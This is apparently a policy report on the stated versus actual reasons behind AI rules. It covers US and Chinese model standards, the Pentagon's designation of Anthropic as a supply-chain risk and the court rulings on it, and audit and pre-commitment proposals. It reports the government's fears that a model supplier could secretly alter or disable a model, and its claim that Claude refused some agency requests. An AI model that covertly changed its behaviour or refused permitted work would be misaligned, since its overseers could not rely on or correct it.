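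An executive order issued the same day turned the second instruction into two principles for federal purchases: a model must be truthful and politically neutral. The order's examples of harm include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Such errors do happen, and an agency that relies on a model for facts has good reason to avoid them.

But the order applies its criterion unevenly. It says models should not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and every dogma it names is one that American conservatives oppose. A model that slanted its answers towards conservative views would also break the neutrality principle, yet the order doesn't mention this. The instruction to NIST is also hard to justify as neutrality, because deleting the word "misinformation" from a guide to risk does not make any model more accurate. Accuracy was probably one of the reasons for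 the purchasing rule, but opposition to DEI very probably determined what the order singled out.

The rule is milder in practice than the order's language suggests. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance tells agencies to get documents from vendors, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. It sets no passing score for neutrality, and a developer can largely comply by disclosing how it has tried to shape its model's answers. The rule also covers only what the government buys, although a developer that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all its customers.

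### China's security test

In China, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before releasing the service to the public. The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but providers follow it to register. It built on a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and kept its main numbers.

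The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values". It includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

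The provider writes its own questions, draws a random sample and checks the answers.

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

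The question requirements reflect what the government cares about most. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the socialist-values and discrimination groups, but only 20 on each risk in the other three groups. If a bank of 2,000 contains 20 questions about trade secrets, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. The model may fail 100 questions in all, so it can leak every trade secret it is asked about and still pass. The stricter refusal test covers the same two groups but not trade secrets or privacy.

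The third test is meant to stop providers from passing by having their models refuse to discuss politics at all. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The authorities therefore want models to discuss these subjects within limits.

"Security" is a broad name for these requirements, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The name is not much of a pretext, since the political aims are clear from the list of risks. Chinese national standards name the organizations that drafted them, unlike the European committee's standards for the AI Act, but outsiders still can't see how the drafters chose the 31 risks or the pass marks.

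China and the United States both use technical requirements to discourage political content they dislike. China's requirements restrict far more speech, because they apply to services for the general public and an unregistered service can't legally launch. But on this narrow point, China's stated reason matches the text of its requirements better, because China states its political preference openly while the American order presents a preference as neutrality.

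### The contract behind the Anthropic designation

In both cases the evidence comes mostly from published texts. The Pentagon's 2026 decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk is much better documented, because Anthropic sued.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the department's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

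Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department suspected that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity, and the company did talk about its position in public. But it also offered to help the department switch to another supplier and stood to lose a large contract, so it was probably sincere about the two restrictions, even if it also enjoyed the attention.

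On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media.

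### The government's case

Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March under two different laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. The department would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

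Michael described a risk that had grown in stages. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He later said the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's leaders telling the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line.

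In court the government added that AI models are opaque, so a supplier could hide a harmful change in a new version. It also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The government denied punishing Anthropic for its opinions, noting that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years but the department acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. The department also kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, and said it would not have done so if speech had been the problem. The government also argued that judges should defer to the military's predictions about security.

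Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers defended a much narrower restriction. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

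Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer filed a brief on the government's side, but the point is reasonable, since soldiers need to know in advance what their software will do. Both sides agreed that the department could choose another supplier. The argument supports ending the contract better than it supports calling Anthropic a security threat.

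### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Citing the census case, she found that the government's stated reason appeared to be a pretext. Much of the evidence she relied on concerned timing, consistency and conduct.

The department's records mentioned no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before Hegseth announced the designation. Michael dated his memo one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the next day. The government replied that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process starts, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court had accepted this. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

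The government's stated reason also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access or change a model once the department has installed it. Michael's next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

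The department had not treated Anthropic as a likely saboteur, either. Hegseth's threat to compel the company to supply Claude makes little sense if he thought it might poison the model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". A signed contract would have removed the restrictions that worried the department, which partly explains the email, but it would not have stopped a company willing to sabotage the military.

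Lin also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk and that the record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the law required Hegseth to consider. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

Lin's free-speech ruling depended on almost the same question that this report uses to define an actual reason. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, not just that it could have. Lin decided that the government had failed to prove this, partly because Anthropic had held similar restrictions for two years without losing the department's trust.

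The evidence is more mixed on speech than on sabotage. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to the contract term. He would probably not have designated Anthropic if it had accepted by the deadline, so its refusal was very likely one actual reason for the designation. But weeks of press coverage had made the dispute public by then, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Anger at the publicity may well explain why he tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor instead of just ending the contract.

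### The Washington ruling

Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

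On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law at issue defines risk broadly. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, it covers the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, regardless of motive.

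ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the question for them was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to do work it considered necessary and authorized by contract.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The court also relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

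Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had applied a narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

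Whether the government's stated reason was the actual one therefore depends partly on which law it used. The majority read the broader law to mean that open restrictions on Claude can themselves be the risk, so the department could state something close to its probable actual reason and win. Under Section 3252, it had to present the same restrictions as a sign of possible sabotage, and there is very little evidence that anyone at the department seriously feared sabotage.

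On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it thinks the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

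For now, Lin's ruling blocks the designation under Section 3252, but the other designation remains in force. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

### How an agency differs from a developer

Because of the lawsuit, the department had to produce its file, whereas a developer that drops a benchmark can usually keep its emails private and doesn't have to explain itself to a judge. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have learned that a four-page memo, written after the announcement, contained almost all of the government's reasoning. Even Anthropic did not receive one of the determinations dated 3 March until 19 March, according to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026).

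Court review may also fail to reveal the actual reason for a decision. A judge compares the decision with a particular law, and that law may make the motive irrelevant, as the Washington majority held here. Review is also less useful for a change of name or mission. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick had to defend his reasons in court, and a public institute's research priorities rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

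An agency can do more damage than a developer by giving a false reason for a decision, because the agency's decision binds other people. Other developers could keep using SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped. But after Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk, more than a hundred of its business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with defense. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

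Agencies can also keep evidence secret for reasons that a developer can't invoke. Section 3252 lets the secretary limit what the government discloses about a designation, which is sometimes necessary because revealing how officials discovered a hostile supplier could help the supplier hide. In this case the government filed its whole record publicly, so anyone could see how little it contained. If the department had classified the memo, a judge might still have read it in private, but the public would have had to accept the department's claim of a threat without seeing the evidence.

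## Rules meant to hold choosers to their stated reasons

Few choices of a benchmark or safety standard lead to a lawsuit like Anthropic's, but other rules could expose a chooser's reasons. They could require the chooser to name its tests in advance, list every test it ran, have an outsider hold the test questions, or record why it rejected the alternatives. Some legislators have gone further and required outside audits by law.

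### Pre-commitment

Under pre-commitment, a developer names its tests and says how it will run and score them before it knows the results. Outsiders can then compare the list with the launch announcement. This catches a developer that publishes only the tests its model did well on, even if it sincerely believes those tests are the most valid. A developer could still choose its tests for the results it expects without being caught.

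Medicine has tried such rules on a large scale. In many countries, researchers who run a clinical trial must register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure, before the trial starts. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers report what they registered. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 and compared each paper with the trial's protocol or registry entry.

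The trial reports omitted 386 of the 915 outcomes specified in advance (42%) and added 365 new ones without disclosing that they were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites an earlier count of 354 omissions and 357 additions. Researchers reported 76% of their main outcomes correctly, compared with 55% of secondary ones.

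These figures do not show why the authors made the changes. Some may have planned to publish the missing outcomes in a later paper, and Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge motives. But they cite a 2015 review of similar research, which included eight studies of whether such changes made results look better. In half of the trials in those studies, the changes favored statistically significant outcomes.

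All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that lets authors change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change. Goldacre's team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although their papers added three or four undeclared outcomes per trial. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

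Registration therefore made the changes detectable but did not prevent them, and the journals did little once they knew. A register of AI tests would need someone with the job of checking it and the power to publish what they find. One person could check the 139 launches that Baack and colleagues surveyed in about six months, even at seven hours each.

AI developers would find it harder than doctors to fix a list far in advance. Doctors can use survival as an outcome for decades, but an AI benchmark can come close to saturation within months, as SWE-bench Pro did. A developer could therefore commit to a rule for replacing benchmarks as well as a list. For example, it could promise to drop a benchmark once models from two companies pass 90%, and to replace it with the next one on a published reserve list. It could also make other changes if it declared them, as CONSORT allows.

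Developers can also run a benchmark on dozens of unfinished versions of a model, so a list of chosen benchmarks dated a week before launch may come after most of the results. To be convincing, the list has to predate the first run on any version of the model, which can usually be verified only from the developer's own logs. A developer could also name every popular benchmark in advance and then advertise the five best results. Clinical trials limit this by separating primary outcomes from secondary ones. The trials in COMPare had an average of 1.4 primary outcomes each, and a developer could likewise name two or three main benchmarks.

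### A list of every test

A complete list of the tests a developer ran would show readers which results it left out of the announcement. The list could work even without scores, because customers would know which tests the developer had run, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires, and could treat a missing score as bad news.

This remedy catches selective reporting even when nobody chose the tests in advance. Some omissions have good reasons, such as a broken answer key, so the developer should be able to give a reason beside each one. Outsiders could then check whether the developer also left out tests that had the same fault but on which it did well. A checklist like STREAM, by comparison, helps readers interpret the tests that a report describes.

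A developer can evade the rule by counting tests loosely, for example by calling an early run "debugging" or by listing a benchmark once after trying it with ten harnesses. Meta's 27 private variants on LMArena would count as one entry under a loose rule and 27 under a strict one. An auditor who could read the developer's computing logs would catch much of this. COMPare suggests that the rule would also need a penalty for developers who ignore it, since medical authors left out 42% of their outcomes even though anyone could look most of them up.

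### Held-out tests

When an outside organization holds the test questions, a developer can't train on them or choose the ones that suit its model. NIST has started such a program, AITE, which tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will begin with models that handle both images and text.

Held-out tests are good at exposing scores that come from memorized answers. Memorization may partly explain why open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. Held-out tests reveal less about why a developer chose them. Developers can still decide which ones to enter and, unless the operator limits attempts, can submit many versions of a model and release the best.

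Readers must also trust the operator instead of the developer. They can't see whether the questions are fair or the answers correct, and many errors in FrontierMath remained for well over a year. Before any model takes the test, the operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would be different after almost any change to the file. Once the operator retires the test and releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the operator didn't replace questions after seeing the scores. They can also look for mistakes, although by then people may have relied on the results for a year or more.

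### Written reasons for rejecting alternatives

A chooser could publish the options it considered and the criterion that ruled out each one. An outsider could then run the consistency test on every option, including the winner, to see whether the chooser held only the losers to its criteria. The test works equally well on pretexts and rationalisations, because the outsider can test the argument without knowing what the chooser believed. On a standards committee, access to the minutes would serve a similar purpose.

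The chooser can undermine such a record by leaving a strong alternative off the list, using criteria too vague for any option to fail, or writing the list after the decision. The evidence that such records work comes from individual disputes rather than a count like COMPare's. In the Anthropic case, the lack of any record that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures helped defeat one of the two designations, but only because Anthropic could go to a judge.

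NIST has drafted voluntary guidance that may encourage better records. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

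In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the draft's aims and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. Other evaluators have begun to refer to the guidance, AI 800-2. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) points readers to it, among other sources, for more on testing AI agents, including how to design the software around the model.

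Outsiders can also use the guidance to judge CAISI. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro report, published a month after the comment period closed, CAISI claimed pre-commitment without giving a date, which is less transparent than what it was asking of other evaluators.

### Who sets the standard for an audit

When a law provides for audits, someone still has to decide what the auditor checks and how. Legislators in Illinois and California have handled this differently.

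In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an audit every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

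Each developer must write and follow a safety framework, so it still sets most of its own thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which compares the two states, must report any material deviation and the rationale for it. This requirement would catch a company that publishes one rule and follows another, but probably not one that changes the rule first, as Anthropic did with its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

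Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and bars the auditor and the audited company from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state did not name a detailed standard, and few standards for auditing AI are generally accepted yet. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the field "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an auditing bill. They had an interest in saying so, but NIST's description of evaluation practices is not much more encouraging. The first auditors will therefore have considerable freedom to choose their methods.

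In California, SB 813 went through three different answers to the same question.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the safety standard? | What could a developer gain in court? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Private organizations approved by the Attorney General | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care |
| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |
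| September 2026, as signed | No state standard; each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the presumption, which a plaintiff could have tried to rebut. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill at the time as giving certified models "civil immunity".

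Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. An organization applying for designation must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. This is a mild form of pre-commitment, because the organization names its tests before it has a particular client's results. Outsiders may not learn much about those tests, since the organization's annual report to the agency and legislature need only summarize its methods.

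A developer does not have to hire one of these organizations. If it does, it can pay the auditor market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. A developer could compare the auditors' benchmarks and hire the auditor whose tests suit its model. An auditor that wants more clients would then have a reason to choose such tests, and it could sincerely defend them as valid.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bans unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The summary of the final law includes no such period, only a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. This leaves auditors to judge for themselves whether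 a recent or future job with a client would impair their independence, much as AEF-1 does.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives the companies that signed it more discretion, because their pledge to use an outside evaluator is voluntary. A company that chooses its evaluator also has a lot of influence over the tests. But the pledge is public and dated, so outsiders can compare it with what each company later does.

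### What supporters and opponents stand to gain

In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Other supporters' reasons fit an earlier version of the bill better than the law that passed. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the standards commission because it could update technical requirements faster than the legislature could. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, said the state would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would check them. The legislature removed the commission and its standards on 24 August.

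The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed the removal of the commission but still opposed the bill, objecting that California had no meaningful criteria for deciding whether an auditor's benchmarks were sound. Yet the commission might have supplied such criteria. The group's two positions are consistent only because it wanted international bodies to write the standards instead. That would avoid conflicting state rules, which benefits anyone who sells software across borders. It would also move the decision to committees where the group's members can have more influence. Microsoft and IBM, for example, each had several employees on the European AI committee, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

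OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the California bills. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treats their approval as a reason for doubt, and the final SB 813 requires little of them. A developer can ignore it, or get a favorable audit and show it to a court. The Business Software Alliance sees the audit provision as a burden, because companies may feel they need an audit to defend themselves.

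OpenAI announced its support only hours before the governor signed, when it could hardly have affected the outcome. The trade group that opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier lists OpenAI as a member, though members may not agree with every letter the group sends. Anthropic's endorsement is easier to reconcile with its other statements. In June 2026 its chief executive had called for mandatory outside testing, and the company had proposed public or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent. SB 813 provides neither, so Anthropic accepted less than it had asked for.

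Both companies also supported the Illinois bill, and their support is better evidence of sincerity because the bill's audits are compulsory. But even the $3 million penalty for breaking the law is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited.

A voluntary standard can become compulsory later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers that take part may help shape the tests they will later have to pass, so the public needs to know what each participant proposed and why.

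### A record that outsiders can test

Suppose a fictional agency, the Northland Cyber Office, needs a benchmark to decide which AI models require extra safeguards against hacking. Its shortlist is Alder, Birch and Cedar. The office will choose the one that outside experts find most realistic among those that pass all four criteria.

| Criterion | Pass mark | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
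| Best score so far | at most 80% | 91% | 48% | 55% |
| Tasks never made public | at least 50% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Tasks that experts call realistic | at least 75% | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| Cost of testing one model | at most $20,000 | $2,000 | $36,000 | $14,000 |
| Decision | | rejected: saturated and public | rejected: too expensive | chosen |

Outsiders can remove one criterion at a time and see whether the result changes. Without the cost limit, Birch would win. Removing any other single criterion makes no difference, because Alder fails two of them. The cost limit is therefore the actual reason for choosing Cedar over Birch. If the office said it chose Cedar as "the most realistic test available", that would be false according to its own table. It could truthfully call Cedar the most realistic test that met its requirements and its budget.

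Now suppose that Northland's largest AI company leads on Cedar and trails on Birch. A critic suspects that the office set the cost limit to exclude Birch. The table can't settle this, so the office should also publish:

1. The decision that the benchmark will inform.
2. Who could nominate benchmarks, and every nomination it received.
3. The date on which it fixed each criterion and pass mark, with a copy lodged outside the office.
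4. The source of every figure in the table.
5. Which models' scores its staff had seen by each date.
6. Each official's relevant interests, and their votes on each criterion and on the final choice.
7. What would make it reconsider.

If the office lodged the $20,000 limit on 2 March and first learned Birch's price on 20 March, it probably did not invent the limit to exclude Birch, though the critic could still ask whether staff could have guessed the price. If the office instead lowered the limit from $40,000 on 21 March, it would have to show that something else, such as a budget cut, had caused the change. The critic could also check whether the office had recently paid more than $20,000 per model for similar tests, and whether the list of nominations included a fourth benchmark, as realistic as Birch and as cheap as Cedar, that the office had ignored.

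A year later, Birch's owner cuts the price to $18,000. Birch now passes every criterion and is more realistic than Cedar, so the office's own rule requires it to switch. If it switches and the local company loses its lead, cost was very probably the real objection. The office might instead keep Cedar so that it can compare new results with old ones. That concern is legitimate, but the office could have foreseen it just as easily a year earlier and did not list it then.
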